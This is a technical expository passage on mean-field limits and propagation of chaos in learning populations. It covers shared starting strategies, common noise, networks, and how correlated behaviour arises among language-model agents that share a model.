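Suppose that a finite population of size N has a stationary distribution, meaning a distribution over its possible states that the dynamics leaves unchanged. *On Mean Field Convergence and Stationary Regime* (Benaïm and Le Boudec, 2011) shows that any limit of these distributions as N grows is also stationary for the mean-field equation. The proof starts the population from its stationary distribution and runs it for a fixed time t. By definition, the distribution is the same afterwards. For large N, the population also closely follows the mean-field equation up to time t, so the equation must leave any limit of the stationary distributions unchanged.

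If every solution of the equation approaches the same state, only the distribution that puts all its weight on that state qualifies. This also requires that the stationary distributions do not escape to infinity, which they cannot do when strategies lie in a cube. The empirical distribution is then nearly the same at all late times and in all runs, so pairs factorise in the long run too. *On the Rate of Convergence of Mean-Field Models* (2015) points out that, besides finite-time convergence and stability, one must justify interchanging the limits. The theorem of Benaïm and Le Boudec does so here.

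An equation with a cycle leaves a second kind of distribution unchanged, one that weights each part of the cycle in proportion to the time solutions spend there. All learners in a population share a phase, the point on the cycle that the population has reached. If f_θ is the single-learner distribution at phase θ, the long-run pair distribution is the average of the products f_θ × f_θ over all phases, which is generally not itself a product.

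For example, if the share of cooperators oscillates as 1/2 + 0.3 sin θ, with every phase equally likely, the covariance between two learners' actions equals the variance of this share, 0.045, however large the population is. In the one-round prisoner's dilemma, the long-run mean payoff is 2.205, whereas the product of the long-run single-learner distributions gives 2.25. Computing the product at each phase and then averaging gives the correct value.

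This is consistent with propagation of chaos. At a fixed time after an independent start, a large population has almost the same phase in every run, so pairs factorise even while everyone oscillates. But chance shifts the phase slightly in each run, and nothing corrects these shifts. They accumulate over time, as they do in the mean of the noisy learners without a pull, until the population could be at any phase.

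Engineers met this problem in computer networks, where the "decoupling assumption" treats devices as independent in the long run. Benaïm and Le Boudec (2008), in *A Class Of Mean Field Interaction Models for Computer and Communication Systems*, criticised the fixed point method, which is usually used with this assumption. The method looks for a state that the mean-field equation leaves unchanged and, if there is exactly one, takes it as the long-run distribution of a single device.

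Their counterexample is a model of malware among 1,000 computers, each of which is susceptible, infected but dormant, or infected and active. An active computer can activate a dormant one with a probability proportional to D/(h + D), where D is the share of dormant computers. With h = 0.3, every solution approaches the only stationary state. With h = 0.1, there is still only one stationary state, but it is unstable, and all other solutions approach a cycle. The simulated population also cycles. Two computers are then independent only given the current shares of the three states.

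*On the Asymptotic Validity of the Decoupling Assumption* (Cho, Le Boudec and Jiang, 2011) measured the resulting error in a model of Wi-Fi. Devices share a channel, and if two transmit in the same time slot, their transmissions collide and fail. A device attempts to transmit with a probability that depends on how many collisions it has just had in a row. The standard analysis assumes that devices are independent and have a constant collision probability, and it solves a single equation for that probability.

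In one example, two classes of 640 devices follow different rules. The equation's unique solution gives a collision probability of 0.912, but the average in a simulation of 120 million slots was 0.869. The collision probability oscillated with a period of 19,000 to 20,000 slots and showed no sign of settling. The mean-field equation predicted both the oscillation and its period, so the error came entirely from assuming that the population would settle.

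In another example, with 1,200 identical devices, the equation has three solutions. The collision probability stayed near 0.540 or 0.952 for long stretches and occasionally jumped from one to the other. Its overall average was 0.832, so it must have spent roughly 70% of the time near the higher value. Here, too, the long-run pair distribution is a mixture, with one component for each of the two stable states.

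Such behaviour may be uncommon in practice. Cho and colleagues call the oscillating example rare. In both examples, devices try more often after a first collision, whereas the standard protocol makes them wait longer. Cho and colleagues also prove that for identical devices the decoupling assumption holds in the long run if no device ever attempts to transmit with probability above 1/N. *The Stationary Behaviour of Fluid Limits of Reversible Processes* (2010) shows that the long-run behaviour of reversible processes, which look statistically the same when run backwards, concentrates on stationary points. This rules out cycles, so a unique stationary point is enough for independence to hold in the long run.

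### When chance picks the outcome for everyone

A population can also start exactly between two outcomes, as it can in the naming game, a standard model of how conventions arise. Each learner knows name A, name B or both. When two learners meet, one of them says a name it knows, chosen at random if it knows both. If the listener already knows that name, both learners keep only that name. If not, the listener learns it and then knows both.

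Let u be the share of learners who know only A minus the share who know only B, and let z be the share who know both. Adding up the possible meetings shows that, under random pairing, u grows on average by a fraction z/2 per step. If u is exactly zero, the mean-field equation keeps it at zero and has a stationary state in which 38.2% know only A, 38.2% know only B and 23.6% know both, and 61.8% of meetings succeed.

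In a finite population, u is never exactly zero for long. If every learner starts with one name at random, u is typically about 1/√N, and near the stationary state it grows by almost 12% per step. It becomes large after roughly 30 steps with 1,000 learners and 60 with a million. One name then takes over, and eventually every meeting succeeds. By symmetry, each name wins half of the runs, so A and B are always equally likely for a single learner. But two learners in the same run end up using the same name, like the copiers, who all follow one coin toss.

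Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli (2024), in *Emergent Social Conventions and Collective Bias in LLM Populations*, ran a similar game with language models. In the main experiment, each population had 24 agents, all running the same model. At each time step, two random agents each picked a name from ten single letters. They gained 100 points if the names matched and lost 50 if they did not. The prompt listed the agent's last five games but did not mention that the agent belonged to a population. The experiment used three Llama models and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, with up to 40 runs per model.

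At first several names were about equally popular. Then one took over, and with every model except the oldest, Llama 2, the whole population agreed by about the fifteenth round. Populations of up to 200 agents also reached agreement about as quickly. Ashery and colleagues describe this as symmetry breaking, because the population settles on one of many possible names. The winning name varied from run to run, but some names won more often than others.

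Agreement makes two agents dependent only if the name they agree on varies between runs, and the dependence is stronger when wins are spread more evenly among the names. If one of two names wins 60% of all runs, two agents both end up using it with probability 0.6, whereas the product form gives 0.36. By contrast, when agents could choose any letter of the alphabet, populations systematically settled on A, which most agents preferred before their first game. These agents agreed just as completely, but the outcome hardly varied between runs, so the pair distribution was close to a product.

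A favourite can also emerge without any initial preference. When the only names were Q and M, populations of Llama 3.1 agents favoured M, even though agents with no history chose it 50.8% of the time, statistically indistinguishable from an even split. Agents almost always kept a name after a success and switched after a failure. The preference for M appeared at the third game. An agent that had failed first with M and then with Q chose M with probability 0.85, but one that had failed in the opposite order chose Q with probability only 0.45. Overall, 56% of third choices were M, and later games amplified the lead.

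The chance imbalance that starts the process shrinks like 1/√N as the number of agents N grows, while a bias in the agents' rule does not shrink. By this scaling, a bias that gives one name 60% of the runs with 24 agents would give it about 95% with 1,000. In a very large population, chance therefore decides the outcome only if the rule is exactly or almost exactly symmetric between the names.

A small group can overturn even complete agreement. Ashery and colleagues started populations in full agreement on the weaker of two names and added agents that always used the other. For Llama 3, a committed group of 2%, or one agent in a population of 48, was enough to convert everyone. One agent among many has a negligible effect on the distribution of the others at any fixed time, but over a long enough time it can determine what all of them do.

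## What independence of the initial strategies contributes

If learners start with independent strategies, random pairing keeps them nearly independent, but it doesn't usually remove dependence that was there at the start. If a shared influence shaped all the initial strategies, its effect can stay in the pair distribution forever, however large the population is and however often partners change.

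### Four ways to start

In their simulations, McAvoy and colleagues draw each learner's strategy independently from one fixed distribution. A modeller could also give everyone the same known strategy, such as tit-for-tat. The joint distribution is then still a product, because a constant is independent of everything else. But if the modeller picks the common strategy at random, one learner's strategy reveals all the others, as with the copiers. More generally, the modeller can first pick a distribution Q at random and then draw the learners' strategies independently from Q. By de Finetti's theorem, every infinite exchangeable population has this form.

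The table gives an example of each start, using only tit-for-tat and unconditional defection in the long repeated game with payoffs 3, 0, 5 and 1.

| Start | Example | Expected mean payoff | Value from the product form |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independent draws from one distribution | Each learner tosses its own fair coin to choose between the two strategies | 1.5 | 1.5 |
| One known strategy | Everyone plays tit-for-tat | 3 | 3 |
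| One randomly drawn strategy | One fair toss decides for everyone | 2 | 1.5 |
| Independent draws from a random distribution | One fair toss decides whether each learner picks tit-for-tat with probability 0.9 or 0.1 | 1.82 | 1.5 |

Two tit-for-tat players earn 3 each, and two defectors earn 1 each. When a tit-for-tat player meets a defector, it loses the first round and then both defect, so over 10,000 rounds both average almost exactly 1. If each learner plays tit-for-tat with probability p, independently of its partner, the mean payoff is therefore 1 + 2p². If p varies between runs and has mean m, the expected mean payoff is

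1 + 2m² + 2Var(p),

and the product form leaves out the last term.

What happens later follows from the proof for independent starts. Suppose the random choice of Q has produced a particular distribution q. From then on the learners are independent draws from q, so after t steps the joint distribution of any k of them is within k² · 4ᵗ / (6(N − 1)) of a product. The factors of this product are copies of f_t^q, the solution of the mean-field equation that starts from q. The bound is the same for every q, so it still holds after averaging over Q:

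μₖ(A₁ × … × Aₖ; t) ≈ E[ f_t^Q(A₁) · … · f_t^Q(Aₖ) ].

The k-learner distribution is thus close to a mixture of products at every later step. For two learners this gives

μ₂(A × B; t) − μ₁(A; t) μ₁(B; t) ≈ Cov( f_t^Q(A), f_t^Q(B) ).

The covariance does not shrink as N grows, and it disappears only if every possible starting distribution leads to the same distribution at time t. The coupling bound for small learning rates does not depend on q either, so the same reasoning covers thousands of small steps.

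When everyone starts with the same strategy, no approximation is needed. Two gradient learners with identical strategies make identical changes, so the whole population stays identical. Each learner therefore follows the path it would follow in a fixed pair with a copy of itself, even if it changes partners. McAvoy and colleagues point out that two unconditional cooperators who learn selfishly end up defecting against each other. A thousand such learners paired at random also end up defecting, even though random pairing leads to full cooperation when the starting strategies vary.

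### A coin toss between tit-for-tat and defection

Suppose one fair coin toss decides whether all learners start with tit-for-tat or all start with unconditional defection. Neither population ever changes, so the expected mean payoff is always 2. Each learner plays each strategy with probability 1/2. Multiplying these single-learner distributions gives an expected mean payoff of 1.5, because the product pairs tit-for-tat players with defectors half of the time, which never happens in any run. The error of 0.5 does not shrink as the population grows.

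The mean-field equation also gets the single-learner distribution wrong. Starting from the average of the two cases, it describes a mixed population in which defectors do meet tit-for-tat players, and these defectors begin to change. Suppose a defector cooperates with a small probability ε after both players have defected. Against tit-for-tat, each such move earns 0 in one round and 5 in the next, when the partner returns the cooperation and the learner is already defecting again. In a very long game the average payoff is

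(1 + 5ε)/(1 + 2ε),

which rises with slope 3 at ε = 0. Against another defector the average payoff is 1/(1 + ε), with slope −1. With equal numbers of both partners the average slope is +1, so the defectors in the mean-field solution start to cooperate. In the actual runs nobody ever does.

The equation fails here because the single-learner distribution appears in it twice, so the average of two solutions is not generally a solution. A modeller has to solve the equation separately for each outcome of the toss and then average the resulting payoffs.

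In a population where a share p plays tit-for-tat and the rest defect, the average slope for a defector is 3p − (1 − p) = 4p − 1, so defectors begin to cooperate if p exceeds 1/4. In the last row of the table, the slope is 2.6 in half of the runs and −0.6 in the other half, so learning moves in opposite directions from the first steps. A single mean-field solution starting from p = 1/2 describes neither group of runs.

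Shared randomness can also leave the learners' actions uncorrelated at first. Suppose the toss determines whether all learners start with tit-for-tat or unconditional cooperation. Everyone cooperates at the start whatever the outcome, so the actions have zero covariance and the product form gives the correct mean payoff of 3. The tit-for-tat population then keeps its strategy, while the unconditional cooperators learn to defect. In the end, two learners in the same run either both cooperate or both defect, and their actions have covariance 1/4. Uncorrelated initial payoffs or actions therefore do not guarantee that the learners' actions will remain uncorrelated.

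### Independence given a shared cause

Given the outcome of the toss, the learners are independent, so all the earlier results hold and the mean-field equation describes each kind of run correctly. Someone who can observe the starting strategies in one large population doesn't need to know how they arose, because their empirical distribution is close to the q of that run and can serve as the equation's initial condition.

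Shared randomness can also enter after the start. Suppose the learners begin independently, but at every step the same random amount, with variance τ², shifts everyone's strategy. If the learners do nothing else, and we ignore the limits on strategies, the strategies of any two learners have covariance tτ² after t steps. The paper *Optimal control of mean-field limit of multiagent systems* (2025) notes that one should not expect ordinary propagation of chaos under such common noise, even if the individuals start out independent. In the limit, the individuals become independent given the noise, which is called conditional propagation of chaos.

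Carmona and Laurière (2026) state a theorem of this kind in *Mean Field Reinforcement Learning* for agents who act in discrete time. An agent's next state depends on its current state and action, the empirical distribution of all agents' states and actions, a random shock of its own and a common shock. A central planner chooses the policy that all agents follow and may randomise it, which adds a second source of shared randomness.

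The theorem applies to a fixed policy and time as N grows, and assumes that the update rule is continuous in the agent's own state and in the population distribution. If the finite and limit systems use the same random inputs, each agent's state converges with probability 1 to that of a limit agent. The limit agents are independent given the common shocks and the planner's random choices. The empirical distribution converges to their conditional distribution, which remains random. Carmona and Laurière illustrate this with a model of computer security, in which the share of computers in each state still jumps with every common shock after the individual randomness has averaged out.

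The agents in this theorem respond to the whole population, but conditioning on the common shocks also works for random pairing. Given the shocks, each step has its own update rule. The proof of the error bound does not require the rule to be the same at every step, so two learners are again nearly independent given the shocks.

The qualification "in the limit" still matters. *Backward–forward interacting systems with probability-valued strategies and common noise* (2026) points out that only the limiting copies are exactly conditionally independent, because the agents of the finite system continue to influence each other.

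Common noise can also arise within the population. If each of N individuals receives independent kicks with mean zero and everyone feels each kick with strength 1/√N, the kicks add up to a common push whose variance does not shrink as N grows. *Emergence of Common Noise* (2026) gives quantitative conditional results for systems in which the common noise appears only in the limit.

### Weaker conditions than independence

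Exact independence is more than the theorems need, since propagation of chaos in Kac's sense asks only for a chaotic start.

For random pairing, the error bound shows how a slightly dependent start carries over. If e(k, 0) is the total variation distance between the starting distribution of k learners and a product, the earlier recursion gives

e(k, t) ≤ k² · 4ᵗ / (6(N − 1)) + e(2ᵗk, 0)

as long as 2ᵗk is at most N. The second term is the starting error for all the learners who could have influenced the k. If a shuffled deck with equal numbers of two strategies determines the start, this term is at most 2ᵗ⁺¹k/N, which grows more slowly with t than the first.

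A dependent start can even leave learners less correlated than an independent one. After independent starts, the averaging learners become almost perfectly correlated because their common mean varies from run to run. If their initial strategies are dealt from a shuffled deck, which fixes that mean in advance, their correlation is −1/(N − 1) at all times.

Sharp rates need a quantitative condition on the start. Lacker and Le Flem (2022), in *Sharp uniform-in-time propagation of chaos*, study noisy particles that push each other in pairs. They assume that the starting relative entropy of k particles with respect to a product satisfies

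H_k(0) ≤ C₀ k²/N² for every k up to N.

Under the other assumptions, a bound of the same order then holds at all later times. Independent initial states satisfy the condition because their relative entropy is zero. Some families of interacting particle systems in equilibrium also satisfy it.

The proof uses the same hierarchy of entropies as Lacker's earlier work, with an additional damping term:

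dH_k/dt ≤ −c₁H_k + c₂k³/N² + c₃k(H_{k+1} − H_k).

The first term on the right reduces existing dependence, including any left over from the start. It comes from a log-Sobolev inequality, which ensures that noise reduces relative entropy at a steady rate. The noise must also be strong enough compared with the interaction. Arnese and Lacker show that the fourth power of the noise strength must exceed 12γη, correcting a small error in the original, which has 8γη. Here γ measures how sensitive the pushes are to changes in the population, and η measures how slowly the noise removes differences between distributions. For pushes that depend on the whole population in a more general way, Arnese and Lacker prove the sharp rate only for independent starts, but expect the same entropy condition to be enough.

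This condition is demanding enough that the shuffled deck fails it. For two learners the relative entropy is about 1/(2N²), well within the limit. For the entire population of 1,000 it is about 3.7 (in natural units), and it increases by about 1.15 whenever N grows tenfold, so no fixed C₀ covers every N when k = N. For the copiers, the condition already fails at k = 2, because the relative entropy is ln 2, about 0.69, for every N.

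A chaotic start is not enough for some quantities, such as the highest value in a population. That value can depend on a single individual, whom a randomly chosen group of fixed size will almost certainly miss. *Propagation of chaos for maxima of particle systems with mean-field drift interaction* (2022) proves its main result for independent starts and extends it only slightly beyond them. The mean payoff does not have this problem because it depends only on pairs.

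A weak shared influence may also be harmless in practice. If the share of tit-for-tat players varies between runs with a standard deviation of 0.1, the error in the initial expected mean payoff under the product form is only 0.02. But if the average share is close to 1/4, the same variation makes defectors begin to cooperate in only some runs, so a small initial covariance can grow large.

### When dependence fades

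Particles in some systems become independent even after a dependent start, which mathematicians call creation or generation of chaos. *Large-scale concentration and relaxation for mean-field Langevin particle systems* (2025) describes this as stronger than propagation of chaos at all times, since the particles must lose their initial dependence as well as avoid building up more.

Bernou, Duerinckx and Ménard (2025), in *Creation of chaos for interacting Brownian particles*, prove it for noisy particles in a bowl-shaped potential with weak, smooth interactions. The start can be any exchangeable distribution with suitably bounded moments. Let G_t be the difference between the pair distribution and the product of its single-particle distributions. Then

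‖G_t‖ ≤ C ( 1/N + e^{−ct} ‖G₀‖ ),

where the double bars denote a measure of size based on smooth functions of the particles' positions and velocities. Strong initial dependence falls to the usual level of 1/N after a time proportional to log N. The bound involves only the initial dependence between pairs, whereas older methods needed information about much larger groups.

The coupling with comparison particles also explains why the start loses its influence. Each comparison particle now gets an independent starting position instead of that of the real particle. If the forces draw the two together, the initial gap dies away. Miannay (2026), in *Entropic Propagation and Generation of Chaos for McKean-Vlasov Diffusions with Polynomial Growth*, makes this precise for forces that can grow without limit at large distances. For a constant β > 0 that depends on how strongly the forces pull particles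 together,

sum of squared gaps at time t ≤ 2e^{−2βt} · (sum of squared gaps at the start) + C.

Dividing by N gives a mean squared gap of order 1/N once the first term has decayed. The starting distribution does not have to be exchangeable. Miannay also cites a result by Del Moral and Tugaut for particles that all start at the same random point, which corresponds to giving every learner the same randomly drawn strategy. Under similar conditions, the covariance between two such particles becomes arbitrarily small if the population is large enough and enough time has passed.

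These proofs rely on independent noise for every particle and on forces that lead all starts to the same long-run distribution, and the selfish learners have neither. Noise alone is not enough. Lacker and Le Flem give the example of noisy oscillators on a circle whose mutual attraction is strong enough to make them gather. The mean-field equation then has infinitely many stationary distributions besides the uniform one, all rotations of a single non-uniform distribution. If the starting distribution is one of these rotations chosen at random, a large population is still gathered around the same place at any fixed later time, so two oscillators are independent only given that place.

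Memory can also preserve the effect of a common start. *Quantitative propagation of chaos for particle systems with memory* (Le Meur, 2026) studies particles that respond to the population's past as well as its present. Under its conditions, particles that start out independent stay close to independent at all times, but particles that start out dependent are not guaranteed to become independent.

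A simple case within her framework shows why. Suppose a force of strength κ pulls every particle towards zero, and another of strength h < κ pushes it in proportion to the population's average position at time 0. If all the particles start at the same random point X₀, their expected position given X₀ tends to (h/κ)X₀. With h = κ/2, the covariance between any two particles therefore tends to a quarter of the initial variance, even though each particle has its own noise.

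### AI agents that share a model

Several AI agents may run the same language model, or different models trained on much the same data. Whether their starting strategies are independent depends on whether the probabilities take the model as given. If the model and the instructions are known and the agents sample their answers separately, the strategies are independent draws from one distribution. If the model is still unknown, the choice of model affects every agent's strategy, and the strategies are independent only given that choice.

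Similarity between agents differs from correlation. In *Artificial Hivemind*, Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025) gave 100 open-ended requests to more than 70 language models. For each of the 25 models they report in detail, they collected 50 answers per request and compared numerical representations of the texts. The average similarity between a model's own answers exceeded 0.8 in 79% of cases, and the average similarity between two different models' answers ranged from 0.71 to 0.82.

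These figures are high partly because all the answers respond to the same request. In *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026) found that even when two answers to the same request express different ideas, 20% to 32% of such pairs exceed 0.8. The pairs in the original study exceeded 0.8 two to three times as often, so some of the similarity is real.

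Agents' answers can be very similar and still be independent. Schaeffer and colleagues asked 15 models for a metaphor about time, 50 times each, and 80.5% of the answers compared time to a river. Suppose every model uses the river with probability 0.805. Two agents then both use it with probability 0.805², or about 0.65, and knowing one agent's answer doesn't help predict the other's. Now suppose that 80.5% of models always use the river and the rest never do. Two agents that run the same randomly chosen model then both use it with probability 0.805. The overall share is the same in both cases, but the covariance is zero in the first and 0.157 in the second. Distinguishing the cases requires knowing how much the share varies from model to model.

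Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, come closer to measuring dependence. They recorded how often two models chose the same wrong answer to a multiple-choice question when both were wrong.

| Dataset | Models | Questions | Agreement when both are wrong | Agreement if wrong answers were equally likely |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Helm | 71 | 14,042 | 0.60 | 0.33 |
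| HuggingFace | 349 | 12,032 | 0.42 | 0.13 |

Part of this agreement may come from the questions. If one wrong answer accounts for 75% of errors and the other two for 15% and 10%, two independent models that are both wrong agree about 60% of the time. Their answers to a known question are similar but independent, and become correlated when the question is random because it is a shared cause.

Some pairs of models agree much more than others, which tempting wrong answers do not easily explain. Two models from different companies, with no publicly known connection, gave the same answer on 99.87% of the questions that both got wrong. On HuggingFace, agreement was about 7 percentage points higher for models from the same company and 8 points higher for models with the same architecture. More accurate models also agreed more in their errors, even after Kim and colleagues accounted for company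 and architecture. Using several models therefore doesn't guarantee independence, which may become less likely as models become more accurate.

The effect can be large when an outcome depends on many agents. Kim and colleagues simulated firms that each use a language model to rank job applicants and interview the top quarter. If 20 firms ranked the applicants at random and independently, only 0.75²⁰, or 0.3%, of applicants would get no interview. When each firm used a randomly chosen model, around 20% got none. Some of this difference arises because the rankings agree about who is suitable, and that agreement may be correct. Even so, multiplying the firms' separate rejection rates underestimates the share of applicants who get no interview by a factor of about 60.

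When learning agents share a common origin, a modeller can solve the mean-field equation for each model that might be in use and average the results. A population with a known mixture of models needs only one solution, because the initial strategies of randomly paired agents are nearly independent when the population is large. A later update that reaches every agent at once acts as a common shock if its content is uncertain.

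Similarity between agents' starting strategies can change what the population learns even when it creates no correlation. McAvoy and colleagues regard the diversity of starting strategies in their study as an important reason for the good long-run payoffs. In the extreme case where all agents start with the same strategy and follow the same deterministic learning rule, the pair distribution factorises exactly, but changing partners no longer brings any benefit.

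## Repeated partners and networks

Under random pairing, two learners who are about to play each other are no more alike than any other two. But in many real populations, colleagues, neighbours and trading partners meet repeatedly, so the product form can fail for partners even when it holds for learners picked at random.

### Random pairs and partner pairs

Suppose that N learners with independent starts split into random pairs once, before the first step, and then keep their partners. Let ν be the joint distribution of two partners' strategies. Different pairs never influence each other, so two learners who aren't partners are exactly independent at all times. Two learners picked at random are partners with probability 1/(N − 1), which gives

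μ₂ = (1/(N − 1)) · ν + ((N − 2)/(N − 1)) · μ₁ × μ₁.

The pair distribution is therefore within 1/(N − 1) of a product in total variation distance at every step, so a population of fixed pairs stays chaotic in Kac's sense. But its mean payoff is ∫π dν, where ν is the joint distribution of partners' strategies, and ν can be far from a product.

The matching learners move towards their partners. In a fixed pair, the sum of the two strategies never changes, so both learners end up at the midpoint of their starting strategies. If the starting strategies are uniformly distributed, each learner's final strategy has variance 1/24, and the correlation between partners' final strategies is 1. For any population size, the true mean payoff is 0, but the product of the single-learner distributions gives −1/24.

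When pairs are fixed, the equation for ν is closed even without the product form. Two partners' current strategies determine both of their next strategies, so ν at one step determines ν at the next. McAvoy and colleagues point out that the population's mean payoff then approaches the expected payoff of a single pair as N grows.

Similar reasoning applies to random pairing inside separate groups of n learners. Partners always share a group, whereas two randomly picked learners do so with probability (n − 1)/(N − 1). The joint distribution of two partners is that of two learners in a population of size n, so the accuracy of the product form for payoffs depends on n, not N. With 1,000 learners in groups of four, the joint distribution of a random pair is within about 0.003 of a product, but each learner meets each of the three others in its group every third step on average.

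### Experiments with fixed partners

In the prisoner's dilemma of McAvoy and colleagues, fixed pairs settled at a mean payoff slightly above 1, while a single large group reached a mean of 3. The pairs' mean was above 1 because a few of them had learned to cooperate.

The product form would miss most of that excess. If 5% of pairs end up as two tit-for-tat players and all other pairs defect, the mean payoff is 1.1. The product form gives 1.005 because it matches nearly every tit-for-tat player with a defector.

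A learner in a fixed pair responds to only one partner. If both partners drift into unconditional defection, reciprocators elsewhere in the population can't draw them out of it, although they can in the large group. The large group also had an advantage when starting strategies were uniform and when learners searched at random instead of following a gradient, although some random-search runs stopped short of 3.

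In another version of the dilemma, mutual cooperation pays 3, mutual defection pays 0, and a lone defector gets 9 while the cooperator loses 1. Partners do best by taking turns defecting, which gives both an average of 4. In most runs with fixed pairs, the learners learned to defect. Larger groups learned to cooperate, and still larger ones learned to take turns and reached an average of 4. They also got there sooner, even though each learner met any given partner less often. There was no simple threshold for group size, and small groups of more than two did not always reach the best payoff.

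In the battle of the sexes, where partners gain by choosing different actions, fixed pairs did better, with one partner getting 3 and the other 2. If one partner in each pair always chooses the first action and the other always chooses the second, half of the population plays each action. If these learners were paired randomly, they would choose different actions only half of the time and average 1.5. Specialising works only if the partner specialises in the opposite action, which is a strong form of dependence. Taking turns doesn't require opposite specialisations, since both partners can follow the same rule for whose turn comes next.

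The table lists payoffs in the order: both choose the first action, only the learner does, only the partner does, neither does.

| Game | Payoffs | Best average | Fixed pairs | One group of 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prisoner's dilemma | 3, 0, 5, 1 | 3 | slightly above 1 | 3 |
| Prisoner's dilemma with turn-taking | 3, −1, 9, 0 | 4 | mostly defection | 4 |
| Snowdrift game | 3, 0, 4, −1 | 3 | below the best | 3 |
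| Snowdrift game with turn-taking | 3, 0, 9, −1 | 4.5 | 4.5 | 4.5 |
| Battle of the sexes | 1, 3, 2, 0 | 2.5 | close to 2.5 | below the best |
| Prisoner's dilemma with well-paid defection | 4, 0, 5, 3 | 4 | below the best | below the best |

### Partners who stay for a while

Between these extremes, learners might keep a partner for m steps before the whole population pairs up afresh. The m steps then act as one long encounter, because each learner's strategy at the end depends only on the two partners' strategies at the beginning. The proof for fresh partners applies to these long encounters, with mη in place of the learning rate η.

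Partners are nearly independent when they meet and become more dependent the longer they stay together. For matching learners with η = 0.001, the correlation between partners is 0.02 after 10 steps together, 0.20 after 100 and 0.96 after 1,000. The product form can therefore remain a good approximation when partners meet repeatedly, provided that learners change little before they separate.

Economists have studied the assumption of fresh partners because many models of trade and search rely on it. If a share p of a large population is type A and a share q is type B, these models assume that exactly a share pq of the population consists of A agents who meet B agents. Richard Boylan proved in 1992 that a random matching scheme can achieve this in a countably infinite population. He also showed that the deterministic equations approximate a large enough finite population well over finitely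 many periods. His result has the same limitation as the proof for learners, because the population size needed depends on the number of periods.

Darrell Duffie and Yeneng Sun constructed independent random matchings for a continuum of agents and proved an exact law of large numbers for them. The share of each kind of match equals the product of the two types' population shares with probability 1, and the distribution of types follows a deterministic path over time, even if meetings change the agents' types. The theorem requires fresh independent randomness in every period. If agents keep their partners, the products describe only the first period's matches, and later shares depend on how partners have affected each other.

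### Dense networks

On a network, each learner can meet only its neighbours. In a dense network, each learner has so many neighbours that no single one has much influence. Suppose each possible link exists independently with the same probability. The usual mean-field equation still holds in the limit if the average number of neighbours grows without bound, even if much more slowly than N, according to a survey by Ramanan (2024), *Interacting stochastic processes on sparse random graphs*. In the coupling proof, the sampling error then depends on the number of neighbours. A population of a million in which everyone has 1,000 neighbours should therefore have roughly the sampling error of a fully connected population of 1,000.

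Many dense networks have a lasting structure, such as communities or highly connected individuals. Mathematicians describe it by giving each learner a label ξ between 0 and 1 and using a function w(ξ, ζ) for the strength or probability of a link between labels ξ and ζ. This function is called a graphon. There is now a separate strategy distribution f^ξ for each label, and a learner with label ξ and strategy s moves with velocity

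v(s, ξ, t) = ∫∫ w(ξ, ζ) ∇ₛπ(s, s′) f_t^ζ(ds′) dζ,

if w is scaled so that the weights for each learner add up to 1.

*Mean field limit of non-exchangeable interacting diffusions on co-evolutionary networks* (2026) shows that any fixed number of particles become independent as N grows, but each follows the limit process for its own label, so particles that start with the same distribution can end up with different ones. The paper calls this "propagation of independence" to distinguish it from ordinary propagation of chaos. The result also holds when link strengths change over time.

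For two learners with known labels, the pair distribution is the product f^ξ × f^ζ. For two learners picked at random with unknown labels, the labels are independent, so the pair distribution is the product of two copies of the average distribution. For neighbours, the pair distribution is generally not a product, because the network makes some combinations of labels more common than others.

Suppose half of the learners live in a community where 80% cooperate and half in one where 20% do, and 90% of meetings are between members of the same community. Half of the population cooperates overall, and two randomly picked learners act independently. But the actions of two partners have covariance 0.9 × 0.09 − 0.1 × 0.09 = 0.072, so the mean payoff in the one-round prisoner's dilemma is 2.178 instead of 2.25. The product form holds for partners if the model conditions on their communities.

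Graphon limits also exist for other kinds of interaction. *Mean-field limits for stochastic particle systems on dense graphs* (2026) proves a law of large numbers for systems whose sites exchange particles at rates that depend on the sites' labels. *Non-exchangeable mean field games with moderate interactions and common noise* (Djete, 2026) adds interactions over a distance that shrinks as the population grows, but slowly enough that each individual still averages over a growing number of others. Shocks that reach everyone make the distribution for each label random, as they do without a network.

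These limits need not describe every individual. *Hypergraphon mean field games* (Cui, KhudaBukhsh and Koeppl, 2022) studies networks in which the number of links is of order N² and more than two agents can interact at once. Under the usual definition of convergence for such networks, a finite number of agents can deviate arbitrarily from the limiting description, so the paper's guarantees cover only almost all agents.

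### Sparse networks

In a sparse network, the average number of neighbours stays bounded as N grows. If a learner has d neighbours, each accounts for 1/d of the influence on it, and adding learners elsewhere doesn't reduce this share. Fixed pairs are the extreme case d = 1.

Suppose the matching learners start independently on a very large network without short loops, and each moves towards the average of its neighbours. The correlations after 1,000 steps with η = 0.001 are as follows.

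| Neighbours per learner | Correlation between two neighbours |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0.96 |
| 2 | 0.70 |
| 4 | 0.42 |
| 10 | 0.19 |
| 100 | 0.02 |
| everyone, N = 1,000 | 0.006 |

The voter model, in which individuals copy their neighbours' opinions, gives another example. Ramanan simulates it on a tree-shaped network where each individual inside the tree has three neighbours. Each individual independently starts with opinion 1 with probability 0.3. If neighbours stayed independent, an individual would agree with exactly two of its three neighbours with probability 0.365 at all times, because copying doesn't change the expected share of either opinion. The simulated probability is very different, and ad hoc corrections for correlation are also inaccurate.

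On an infinite tree where everyone has three neighbours, we can calculate the long-run correlation between two neighbours' opinions by tracing each opinion back to the individual it came from, then to that individual's source, and so on. Each step moves one trail closer to the other with probability 1/3 and further away with probability 2/3, so the trails eventually merge with probability 1/2. The two neighbours have the same opinion if the trails merge and independent opinions if they don't, so the correlation rises from 0 to 1/2. If everyone has d neighbours, where d is at least 3, it rises to 1/(d − 1).

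When everyone has three neighbours, the trails of two individuals ℓ links apart merge with probability 1/2^ℓ. Most pairs in a large random network are many links apart, so two randomly picked individuals are nearly independent at any fixed time. *Local weak convergence for sparse networks of interacting processes* (Lacker, Ramanan and Wu, 2019) proves a general result of this kind for particles that respond to their neighbours' empirical distribution and receive independent noise. For many random networks, the empirical distribution of the whole population converges to a fixed distribution, that of a typical particle. The joint distribution of a randomly picked pair therefore factorises in the limit, although that of two neighbours does not.

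The result can fail if a modeller studies only part of the network. Suppose each possible link exists with probability 2/N, so learners have two neighbours on average. About 80% of learners then belong to one giant connected component and the rest to small ones. The component containing a randomly chosen learner may be the giant one or a small one, and its empirical distribution remains random in the limit.

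### An equation for a learner and its neighbours

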